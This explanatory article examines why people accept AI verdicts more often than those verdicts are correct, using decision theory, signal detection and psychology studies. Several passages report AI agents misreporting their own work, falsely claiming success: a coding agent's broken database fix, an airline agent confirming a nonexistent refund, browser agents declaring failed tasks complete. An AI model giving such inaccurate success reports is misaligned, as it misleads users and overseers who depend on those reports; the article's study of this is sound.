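# Why people accept AI verdicts more often than the verdicts are correct, and how to measure the excess

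## Acceptance, accuracy and the gap between them

When AI systems answer questions, label images or report on jobs they have carried out, someone has to decide whether to accept the output as correct. In many experiments, people accept a larger share of outputs than is actually correct. Researchers study this gap under names such as over-reliance, overtrust and automation bias. Despite these names, the gap is not necessarily a mistake. A person who cannot check an answer and would lose a lot by doing without it may be right to accept most of the answers they get.

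*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from a collection of real sessions between software developers and coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own). A developer asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before the program looks for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the developer objected, and the code turned out to discard every database command because each one began with a comment.

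That developer had an easy test available, but often there is none. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund to the customer's card when the airline's database has no record of one. The customer has a reason to believe the report and cannot check it.

How often such reports are wrong varies widely with the setting. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent closed by claiming success. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of those claims would be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) covers agents that operate a web browser in environments that the researchers had deliberately altered. Four of the agents signalled completion in nearly every run,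 and 54–85% of those runs had failed. A person who accepted every claim of success would therefore be right about 93% of the time in the first setting and perhaps as little as 15% of the time in the second, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy in the same setting.

### Counting what people accept

A *verdict* is any definite judgement by an AI system, such as "The tables now exist", a diagnosis, or a pass mark on an essay. Each verdict is either correct or wrong. The *justification* is the text that comes with a verdict to support it. *Accuracy* (a) is the share of verdicts that are correct, and the *acceptance rate* (A) is the share that people accept as correct. *Excess acceptance* (E) is the difference in percentage points, E = A − a.

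A report of failure is also a verdict. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, calls a success claim on a failed attempt an "overclaim" and a failure claim on a successful attempt an "underclaim", and both lower a. Error rates also depend on the denominator. Agents in that test wrongly claimed success on between 15.0% and 34.2% of failed attempts, which is not the same as the share of success claims that were wrong. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that 37.24% of 435 work reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim, but a report can contain such a claim even when the job itself was done correctly.

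Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 700 are correct. People accept 665 of the correct verdicts and 240 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Wrong verdicts | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70%, the acceptance rate is 90.5%, and excess acceptance is 20.5 points.

To see what that number consists of, take the two rows separately. The *correct-acceptance rate*, h, is the share of correct verdicts that people accept: 665 of 700, or 95%. The *false-acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong verdicts that people accept: 240 of 300, or 80%. Everything that people accept comes from one row or the other, so

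A = a·h + (1 − a)·f

Subtract a from both sides, writing it as a·h + a(1 − h). The a·h terms cancel, which leaves

**E = (1 − a)f − a(1 − h)**

The first term is the share of all verdicts that were wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that were correct but rejected. In the example, subtracting 3.5% from 24% gives the 20.5-point gap.

So E is wrong verdicts accepted minus correct verdicts rejected, and the two can cancel. Suppose a second group of people sees the same 1,000 verdicts, accepts 140 of the wrong ones and rejects 140 of the correct ones. They accept 700 in all, the same as the number that are correct, so their excess is zero. But they make 280 mistakes, five more than the first group's 275. Now suppose a third group accepts 70% of the verdicts at random, without reading them. On average, they accept 490 correct verdicts and 210 wrong ones, for an excess of zero and 420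 mistakes. E does not measure *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, which the third group's method lacks.

E also doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the two kinds are equally harmful, the first group does slightly better than the second, despite its 20-point excess. If accepting a wrong verdict is more than 1.05 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the second group does better.

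The cancelling happens in real data. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged each of an AI's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems as correct or incorrect. Half of the answers were correct. The table gives three of the five conditions, with the excess calculated from the published rates.

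| What participants saw | Accepted (A) | Correct answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Excess (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 7.3 points |
| Answer with arguments for and against it | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 7.3 points |
| Answer with arguments for it only | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |

The top two rows have the same excess, but people who saw both sides accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Each h and f rests on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could be due to chance. Either way, anyone who looked only at A, or only at E, would conclude that the two-sided arguments had no effect.

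Palod and colleagues also report the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, which they call false trust. It is easy to confuse with f. In the invented example, false trust is 240 out of 905, or 26.5%, while f is 80%. False trust matters to people who have to live with the accepted verdicts, while f measures how well people catch errors.

### Three things that studies call trust

Researchers use "trust" to describe several behaviours, and accepting a verdict is only one of them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on coding assistants for often equating trust with a high acceptance rate. It argues that acceptance also depends on other factors, such as time pressure, and that many developers use these tools despite doubting their accuracy. When studying excess acceptance, it helps to separate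 three measurements.

The simplest measure is whether a person *accepts the verdict*. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants marked an AI's answers about science articles as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, so a = 0.7, as in the invented example. A is the share of answers that participants marked correct. The study measured trust in the system separately, with a questionnaire.

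Another method is to ask people how likely the verdict is to be correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with an AI's answer and explanation and asked them for the probability that the answer was right. Participants don't have to accept or reject the answer in this task. It measures whether their beliefs match the facts, for instance whether answers they rate at 80% turn out to be correct 80% of the time.

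The remaining measurement is whether a person changes their own answer to match the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right, and physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong.

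A result on one of these need not carry over to the others, for reasons that are mostly mechanical.

A person's *acceptance threshold* is how probable a verdict must seem before they accept it. If someone accepts anything above 50%, a hesitant explanation can lower their estimate from 95% to 70% without changing their decision. A study of probabilities would then record a large effect, while a study of acceptance would record none. Close to the threshold, a small change can affect acceptance, since a drop from 52% to 48% turns an acceptance into a rejection.

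A person answering a four-option question may think the AI's answer is probably wrong, giving it a 40% chance of being right, and still choose it because no other option looks better. Steyvers and colleagues could test for this because participants in their multiple-choice experiments estimated the probability that the AI was right and then gave their own answer. Participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, though it was right only about half the time. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording of the explanation, from "not sure" to "sure", matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants' probabilities were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

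Measuring switching also leaves out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start. Only 219 of the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues collected count toward the two rates above. In most of the rest, the physician and the AI were initially both right or both wrong. An acceptance rate would count an answer that already matched the AI's as an acceptance, even though the AI hadn't changed it.

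A switch can be measured even where accuracy is undefined. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people to approve or reject a budget for a fictional flood barrier. The participants first read a recommendation from experts and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. By design, neither side was correct, so E is undefined for this experiment. The results do show that confidence and decisions can respond differently to the same change in the assistant. Giving the assistant a warm tone, or having it tailor its explanations to the participant's background, each weakened its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Neither detectably changed the decisions. In every condition, more than half of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

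Questionnaires about general trust in a system are even further removed from behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that such ratings do not show whether people rely on AI advice in the right cases. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human instructors more than AI but relied on the AI more, partly because asking a person is socially harder. However, in the experiments of *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had just reported low trust were much more likely to reject correct advice, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.90. Those correlations are between group averages, which are usually much more strongly correlated than single decisions are. Trust ratings probably carry some information about acceptance, but they can't replace measuring it directly.

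### Stated confidence and state-change claims

Justifications differ in many ways, such as length and tone. Two features matter most for what follows.

*Stated confidence* is the degree of certainty expressed in a justification, either in words or as a number, as in "I am 90% sure that the return went through."

A *state-change claim* is a report of an observed change in the world or on a screen, such as "After I pressed Submit, the order status changed from Delivered to Return requested."

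A reader can check the second sentence by opening the order page. No single case can refute the first, because verdicts given as "90% sure" should be wrong one time in ten. Testing it requires collecting many such verdicts and seeing whether about nine in ten were correct. *Calibration* is the match between the stated probability and how often the verdicts are correct.

State-change claims are sometimes false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, describes a user who later found that one of 15 files had never changed, although the agent had reported that it had. Cases are harder when the claim is true but the verdict is still wrong. The coding agent in the database case, for example, had edited the code. In one of the altered browser tasks, the agent submitted a product return, received a success response that the researchers had forged, and declared the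 job finished without opening the order status. It could have accurately reported that the site had confirmed the return, and a careful reader might well have wrongly accepted that the job was finished.

To measure how much either feature sways people, a researcher has to keep the verdict and its correctness the same and change only the justification. The resulting change in acceptance is the *persuasion effect*. Because *a* stays fixed, a justification that raises *A* by five points also raises *E* by five points, even if every newly accepted verdict is correct.

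## Why theory expects people to accept more verdicts than are correct

Suppose an AI system is right 70% of the time, and a person must accept or reject each of its verdicts without knowing anything else about them. If accepting a wrong verdict does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the person should accept everything. Out of 1,000 verdicts, that policy leads to 300 mistakes, compared with 420 for the group in the previous section that accepted 70% at random. That group made more mistakes because each verdict it rejected had a 70% chance of being correct. The best policy therefore produces an excess of 30 points without any mistake in reasoning.

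### How costs set the threshold

The result changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let p be the probability that a verdict is correct, as far as the person can tell. Accepting it does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)·C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting it does harm only if it is correct, so the expected cost of rejecting is p·C_FR, where C_FR is the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is the better choice when

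(1 − p)·C_FA < p·C_FR

which rearranges to

**p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)**

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. It is 50% if a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad. If a false acceptance is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and a person who knows only that the AI is right 70% of the time should reject every verdict, which makes their excess −70 points. This person should switch from accepting every verdict to rejecting every verdict when a false acceptance becomes 7/3 (about 2.3) times as bad as a false rejection.

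Real costs can be much more lopsided than that. Suppose the airline customer whose AI agent confirmed a $686 refund would lose the whole sum by believing a false report, and would waste a phone call worth $10 by doubting a true one. The threshold for believing the report is then 686/696, or almost 99%. In the simulated customer-service runs described earlier, perhaps 93% of success claims were true, so at that rate this customer should call to check every time.

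### Evidence about a particular verdict

People usually know something about the verdict in front of them. Suppose the reader can make a quick check that 90% of correct verdicts and 50% of wrong ones pass. Out of 700 correct and 300 wrong verdicts, 630 correct and 150 wrong ones pass. So 81% of the verdicts that pass are correct (630 of 780), compared with 32% of those that fail (70 of 220).

If accepting a wrong verdict is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best policy is to accept the verdicts that pass the check and reject the rest. The person then accepts 78% of verdicts, 8 points more than are correct, and makes 220 mistakes instead of the 300 they would make by accepting every verdict. They still accept half of the wrong verdicts, because the check doesn't catch those.

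A weaker check justifies a larger excess. In the previous section's invented example, one group accepted 95% of correct verdicts and 80% of wrong ones. Careful people with a poor check could produce those rates. Only 35 of the 95 verdicts they rejected were correct (37%), so rejecting those 95 and accepting the other 905 would be right. Careless people who ignored a good check could also produce those rates, with the same 20.5-point excess.

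A reader can treat stated confidence as evidence in the same way. Suppose the AI expresses high confidence in 80% of its correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. Of the 740 high-confidence verdicts, 560 are correct, or 76%. Of the 260 low-confidence verdicts, 140 are correct, or 54%. A rational reader should therefore consider a high-confidence verdict 22 percentage points more likely to be correct. But if wrongly accepting a verdict is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the reader should accept both kinds, because both are more than 50% likely to be correct.

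If a false acceptance does three times as much harm, the same reader should accept every high-confidence verdict and no others. The table shows the best policy for each combination of information and harm from errors.

| What the person knows | Best acceptance rate, equal costs | Excess | Best acceptance rate, false acceptance three times as costly | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that 70% are correct | 100% | 30 points | 0% | −70 points |
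| Also the result of their own check | 78% | 8 points | 78% | 8 points |
| Also the AI's stated confidence | 100% | 30 points | 74% | 4 points |

Someone can have good reason to accept the high-confidence verdicts and still be wrong to think they are 95% likely to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who read the AI's ordinary explanations generally overestimated how likely its answers were to be right. Whether they were also wrong to follow those answers depends on what else they could have done.

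### When the alternative is the reader's own answer

Anyone who rejects an AI's answer to an exam question has to give another one, so the AI's answer is worth accepting if it is more likely to be right than the person's best alternative. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the AI's answer 82% of the time and it was right about half the time, an excess of more than 30 points. But when they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. They had some sense of when to doubt the AI, since 39% is well below the models' average.

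Departing from the AI's answer lowered participants' accuracy on those responses by six percentage points on average. They departed in 18% of responses, so following the AI every time would have raised their scores by about one point. This fits the overall results, in which participants scored 51% with a model that scored 52%, and 45% with a model that scored 47%. To get the most correct answers, they should have followed the AI slightly more often, even though following it every time would have raised their excess to about 50 points.

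The size of that excess also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. For each model, they selected 350 of 14,042 questions, spread roughly evenly over the model's levels of internal confidence. Few questions in the full set fell into the lowest band, so the models were probably more accurate on the full set than on the sample. Participants who expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use would have been too optimistic. The comparison of 33% with 39% is safer because it compares people with the AI on the same questions, though it applies to people without special knowledge of the subject. An expert might well gain by departing from the AI's answers more often.

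### Separating two kinds of loss

Raees and Papangelis give the field's usual definition of over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, the person who rightly accepts all 1,000 verdicts over-relies on the 300 that are incorrect.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this way of counting leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people assisted by an AI score lower than the AI does alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But under the usual definition, the main problem in the same experiments appears to be that people accept the AI's mistakes.

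Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then chooses between the two. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues then calculate four average scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's first answer, whichever is higher.
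- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that anyone could get with the participant's own reliance level.
- The *behavioural score* is what the participant actually got.

*Reliance loss* is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark. It measures the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the behavioural score. It measures the performance lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark to compare experiments.

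The 90%/50% check shows how this works when the choice is between accepting and rejecting a verdict instead of between two answers. The ideal person makes 780 right decisions out of 1,000. Someone who skips the check and accepts everything makes 700. The shortfall of 80 is all reliance loss, because nobody who accepts everything can do better. Someone who accepts 78% of the verdicts at random makes 612 right decisions. That shortfall of 168 is all discrimination loss, because 78% is the ideal acceptance rate. Random acceptance has a smaller excess than accepting everything (8 points against 30) but leads to 88 more mistakes.

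Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had found that explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so making them more sceptical overall would have barely helped.

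A second reanalysis covered people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Always following the AI beat the participants in nearly every condition.

These estimates can exaggerate discrimination loss. Almost every case in such experiments is unique, so the data can't show how often the AI is right about cases of exactly that kind. The main calculation instead assumes the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen each case's actual outcome, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound, and report that their conclusions held.

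The framework also assumes that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the AI's answer. That is reasonable for an exam question, where everything relevant is on the page. The assumption doesn't fit an agent that reports a change on a screen the user never saw, because the report is itself evidence about what happened.

### The cost of checking

The examples so far assume that checking takes no time or effort. The 90%/50% check prevents 80 mistakes per 1,000 verdicts, so it is worth making only if each check is less than 8% as burdensome as a mistake.

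The check also becomes less useful as the AI improves. If 95% of verdicts are correct, a verdict that fails the check is still correct 79% of the time. If accepting a wrong verdict is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the person should accept it anyway, so the check is pointless. This check becomes pointless once accuracy passes 83%. People who stop checking a system after it gets better may be acting sensibly, even though they will miss errors they used to catch.

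*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users three options: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and spend effort verifying its answer. It defines collective over-reliance as a population's move from verifying to accepting unchecked. A study that records only whether people accepted an answer would miss this move, because it would count answers accepted after verification and answers accepted unchecked as the same behaviour.

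Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when effort alone makes acceptance worthwhile. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task alone costs effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person would be right with probability P_H, the person does at least as well by accepting when

**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)**

Suppose a correct answer earns £1, a wrong one costs £1, and avoiding the effort of working it out is worth 20p. The last term is then 0.1, so someone who would be right 75% of the time alone should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 65% of the time. Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance, and it is for an employer, who wants correct answers and doesn't feel the effort, but the person doing the work is better off accepting.

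They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each image came with the AI's label and its confidence, and participants could accept the label or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p for correct answers they worked out themselves. The third group also earned 3p, but with a targeted bonus of 6p that was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

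| Payment | Took the AI's label without trying | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% |

A bonus of a few pence removed most of the acceptance, so people can't have accepted labels mainly because they believed the AI was right. But accuracy barely changed. Both bonuses also made people less likely to accept the AI's label on images where the AI did better than humans; with the fixed bonus, acceptance of those labels fell from 73.4% to 29.7%. Some participants said they "solved" images even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the money, so people who declined a label did not always doubt it.

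A bonus raises the reward for checking an AI's answer, and a good explanation can make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, where following the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers paid more.

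Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. Checking an AI's argument about a reading-comprehension question takes about as much reading as answering the question. Their own result may be limited to tasks like mazes, where a person can work out whether the AI is right by making the effort. The airline's customer could not find out what is in the airline's database by studying the agent's explanation, however carefully.

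If checking takes time and effort, acceptance should change with pay, time pressure and the difficulty of checking, even if people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy stay the same. The account in which checking is effortless does not predict this. Both accounts treat people as rational, but several psychological theories predict high acceptance for reasons that have little to do with weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

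### Belief as the default

Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposed that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually don't even consider that a statement might be false. In his first experiment on deception, people still leaned towards believing what they heard after the researchers had made them highly suspicious. He first attributed this to lazy thinking, but later saw it as useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

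A rational reader's belief in an AI's verdicts should fall as the AI's accuracy falls, even if no single verdict looks odd. Truth-default theory predicts that belief will change little until something prompts doubt, such as a contradiction or a warning. If the AI's error rate doubled but the new errors looked as plausible as the old ones, the theory predicts that readers would accept about as many verdicts as before.

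The adaptive lie detector account, the main rival to truth-default theory, explains the same behaviour as more deliberate. It holds that people weigh each piece of information by how much they think it reveals, roughly as in the calculations above. Levine and Street (2024) compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*. The theories agree on many predictions, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence for either. It is also uncertain how well truth-default theory applies to AI, because Levine developed it to explain deception between humans, and an AI that gives a wrong verdict may have no motive for a reader to suspect.

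Sometimes the default leads people to reject the AI's verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, and the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector. Participants followed the detector more when it was 89% accurate than when it was 54% accurate, as they should. But the more confident its verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when it called an account a lie. Accepting that verdict means disbelieving a person, so a habit of believing people leads to rejecting it.

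The cost threshold also explains part of this. Calling an honest person a liar is a serious mistake, so C_FA is high, which justifies rejecting many accusations. But the threshold doesn't explain why people depart further from more confident predictions. Some of that may be a measurement artefact, since anyone who stays near the middle of a sliding scale ends up further from an extreme prediction than from a moderate one.

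### Belief on comprehension

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the stronger claim that people can't understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. Psychologists call this the Spinozan model, after the philosopher Spinoza. In the opposing Cartesian model, named after Descartes, people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. As *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* explains, the Cartesian model allows a claim to be stored in memory without being marked as true or false.

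In one of Gilbert's experiments, people read invented word definitions and then learned whether each was true or false. When the researchers distracted them at that moment, they later remembered more of the false definitions as true, but did not remember more of the true ones as false. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies the theory to AI, arguing that a person who reads health advice under stress or time pressure may never reach the stage of questioning it.

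Because checking takes time and effort, we should also expect people to accept more verdicts under time pressure. A rational reader who learns that a verdict is wrong stops believing it immediately, while Gilbert's theory predicts that a distracted reader may go on believing it.

As Steinberg notes, psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive theorists have disputed the Spinozan model for decades. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) made one of the main objections in *Believe It or Not*. Gilbert's false definitions gave readers almost no information, because learning that an invented word does not mean "star" leaves its meaning open. When Hasson and colleagues used statements that were informative even if false, distraction no longer made people remember them as true. People may be able to withhold belief when they have a reason to.

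### Explanations and confidence

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined how a claim could be true and became more confident that it was. Koehler proposed that the task makes people treat the claim as true for a while, which shapes how they see the evidence and keeps them from thinking of alternatives. An AI's justification might have a similar effect by leading the reader through the reasons for one answer.

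A rational reader may also be persuaded by an explanation, because wrong answers are often harder to defend. The theories make different predictions when the AI argues equally well for correct and wrong verdicts. Its explanations then carry no information about which verdicts are correct, so they should leave a rational reader's belief unchanged, while Koehler's account predicts that belief in both kinds of verdict will rise. The main difficulty in applying that account to AI is that people in the experiments he reviewed typically produced the explanations themselves. Reading someone else's explanation may have a weaker effect, and considering reasons for the opposite answer can reduce the effect.

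The *confidence heuristic* is the rule of thumb that whoever sounds surer probably knows more. Thomas and McFadyen (1995), who named the rule, used a game-theoretic model to show that it can work well when two people want the same outcome and each expresses more confidence the better their evidence is. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found that people also use the rule when it misleads them. Their participants compared two fictional financial analysts, both overconfident, and tended to prefer the one who made more extreme forecasts.

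Trusting confident verdicts more is rational when the AI sounds confident more often about correct verdicts than about wrong ones, as in the 80%/60% example. If it sounds confident equally often about both, a rational reader who knows this will ignore the tone. A reader who relies on the heuristic would still accept confident verdicts more often.

*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) provides the main evidence against a simple version of the heuristic. Participants in a mock trial at first found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted some doubt. After learning that both witnesses had got a detail wrong, they preferred the one who had been unsure about that detail.

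The preference reverses only if people find out about the error. The developer in the earlier database example found out as soon as the server restarted. The airline customer might wait weeks for the refund before suspecting anything, and until then would not question the agent's confidence.

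## How to tell readiness to accept from ability to spot errors

Suppose a company replaces an AI system that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time. Its staff still accept 95% of correct verdicts and 80% of wrong ones. Their excess acceptance drops from 20.5 percentage points to just below zero, but they still miss four out of five errors.

The drop follows from arithmetic alone. E cannot exceed 1 − a, because nobody can accept more wrong verdicts than there are. At 95% accuracy, even someone who accepts every verdict, and so catches no errors, has an excess of only 5 points.

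| Accuracy (a) | Largest possible excess | Excess if h = 95% and f = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 37.5 points |
| 70% | 30 points | 20.5 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 3.5 points |
| 95% | 5 points | −0.75 points |

When the AI is more than about 94% accurate, these staff look too sceptical because they reject correct verdicts more often than they accept wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for AI systems that grade other systems' answers. A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is above 75%.

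Dividing E by its ceiling doesn't solve the problem. At 95% accuracy there are 19 correct verdicts for every wrong one, so rejecting an extra 1% of the correct verdicts lowers the result as much as catching an extra 19% of the errors.

The false-acceptance rate, f, has no such ceiling, because its denominator contains only wrong verdicts. It may still change when a model improves, since people may relax or the remaining errors may be harder to see, but then people are missing a different share of the errors. f is harder to estimate for a good model, because the model makes few errors. At 95% accuracy, only 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, so an f of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. With 300 wrong verdicts, the margin is under 5 points. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI's answers wrong, partly because a nearly perfect AI would have made every kind of explanation look harmless.

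However, a low f does not prove skill, because someone who rejects every verdict has an f of zero. A researcher has to compare h and f to find out whether people can tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

### Signal detection

Signal-detection theory describes an observer who must decide whether a faint signal is present. Here, the observer is the person reading an AI verdict, and the signal is the verdict's correctness. In this model, a single number represents how plausible each verdict seems to the reader. Correct verdicts score higher on average, but some incorrect verdicts score higher than some correct ones. The reader accepts every verdict that scores above some cut-off.

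Two numbers then describe the reader. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of correct and wrong verdicts, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual formulas. In the notation used here they are

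**d′ = z(h) − z(f)**

**c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]**

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reader can't tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting.

Suppose an AI's verdicts are right 70% of the time, and 1,000 people each see one verdict with a neutrally worded justification. Another 1,000 people see the same verdicts with confidently worded justifications.

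| | Neutral wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (h) | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (f) | 60% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate (A) | 77.5% | 90.5% |
| Excess (E) | 7.5 points | 20.5 points |
| z(h) | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| z(f) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.64 | −1.24 |

The confident wording raised acceptance by 13 points but hardly changed people's ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. They accepted 70 more correct verdicts and 60 more wrong ones, so they made ten fewer mistakes. This is an improvement only if a false acceptance does less than about 1.17 times as much harm as a false rejection.

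"Hardly changed" is imprecise, because with samples of this size the margin of error on the difference between the two d′ values is about 0.3. The wording could have made discrimination noticeably better or worse.

The model also connects c to the acceptance threshold. The odds that a verdict exactly at the cut-off is correct are a/(1 − a) multiplied by e^(d′c). Such a verdict has a 58% chance of being correct with neutral wording and a 46% chance with confident wording, so people who saw the confident wording behaved as though they had lowered their threshold by 12 percentage points. But the results would be identical if their threshold had stayed the same and the confident wording had made every verdict seem more plausible by the same amount. No calculation from h and f can distinguish the two explanations.

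The formulas also distinguish the two groups in Palod and colleagues' experiment that had the same excess. Both had a criterion of about −0.19, but d′ was 0.16 for people who saw only the answer and 0.54 for those who saw arguments on both sides. The difference in d′ could be due to chance.

The distinction affects what a designer should try to fix. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure did better in all ten datasets. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People given ordinary advice could have matched the procedure just by accepting more of it. When judging whether book reviews were positive, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their readiness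 to accept advice was already close to neutral, so to match the procedure they would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that the plausibility of correct and wrong verdicts follows bell curves with the same spread. AI errors may not fit this assumption, because some are absurd and others look flawless. Suppose wrong verdicts average one standard deviation less plausible than correct ones but have 1.5 times the standard deviation. If readers lower their cut-off for accepting a verdict from midway between the two averages to well below both, the calculated d′ rises from 0.83 to 1.33, although their ability to spot errors hasn't changed.

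Readers might instead recognise some verdicts with certainty, as correct or as wrong, and guess about the rest, without weighing plausibility at all. If they recognise the same share of correct and wrong verdicts, that share is h − f, which in the example falls from 25 points under neutral wording to 15 under confident wording. On this model, confident wording made people much worse at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The claim that discrimination stayed the same therefore depends on the bell-curve model being right.

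Researchers can test the model by changing readers' readiness to accept in a way that should not affect discrimination, and checking that d′ stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models that judged whether a text was written by an AI. It swapped the order of the answer options and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. With human readers, researchers could vary the penalty for each kind of mistake. They could also ask readers how sure they are, since each level of certainty acts as a separate cut-off.

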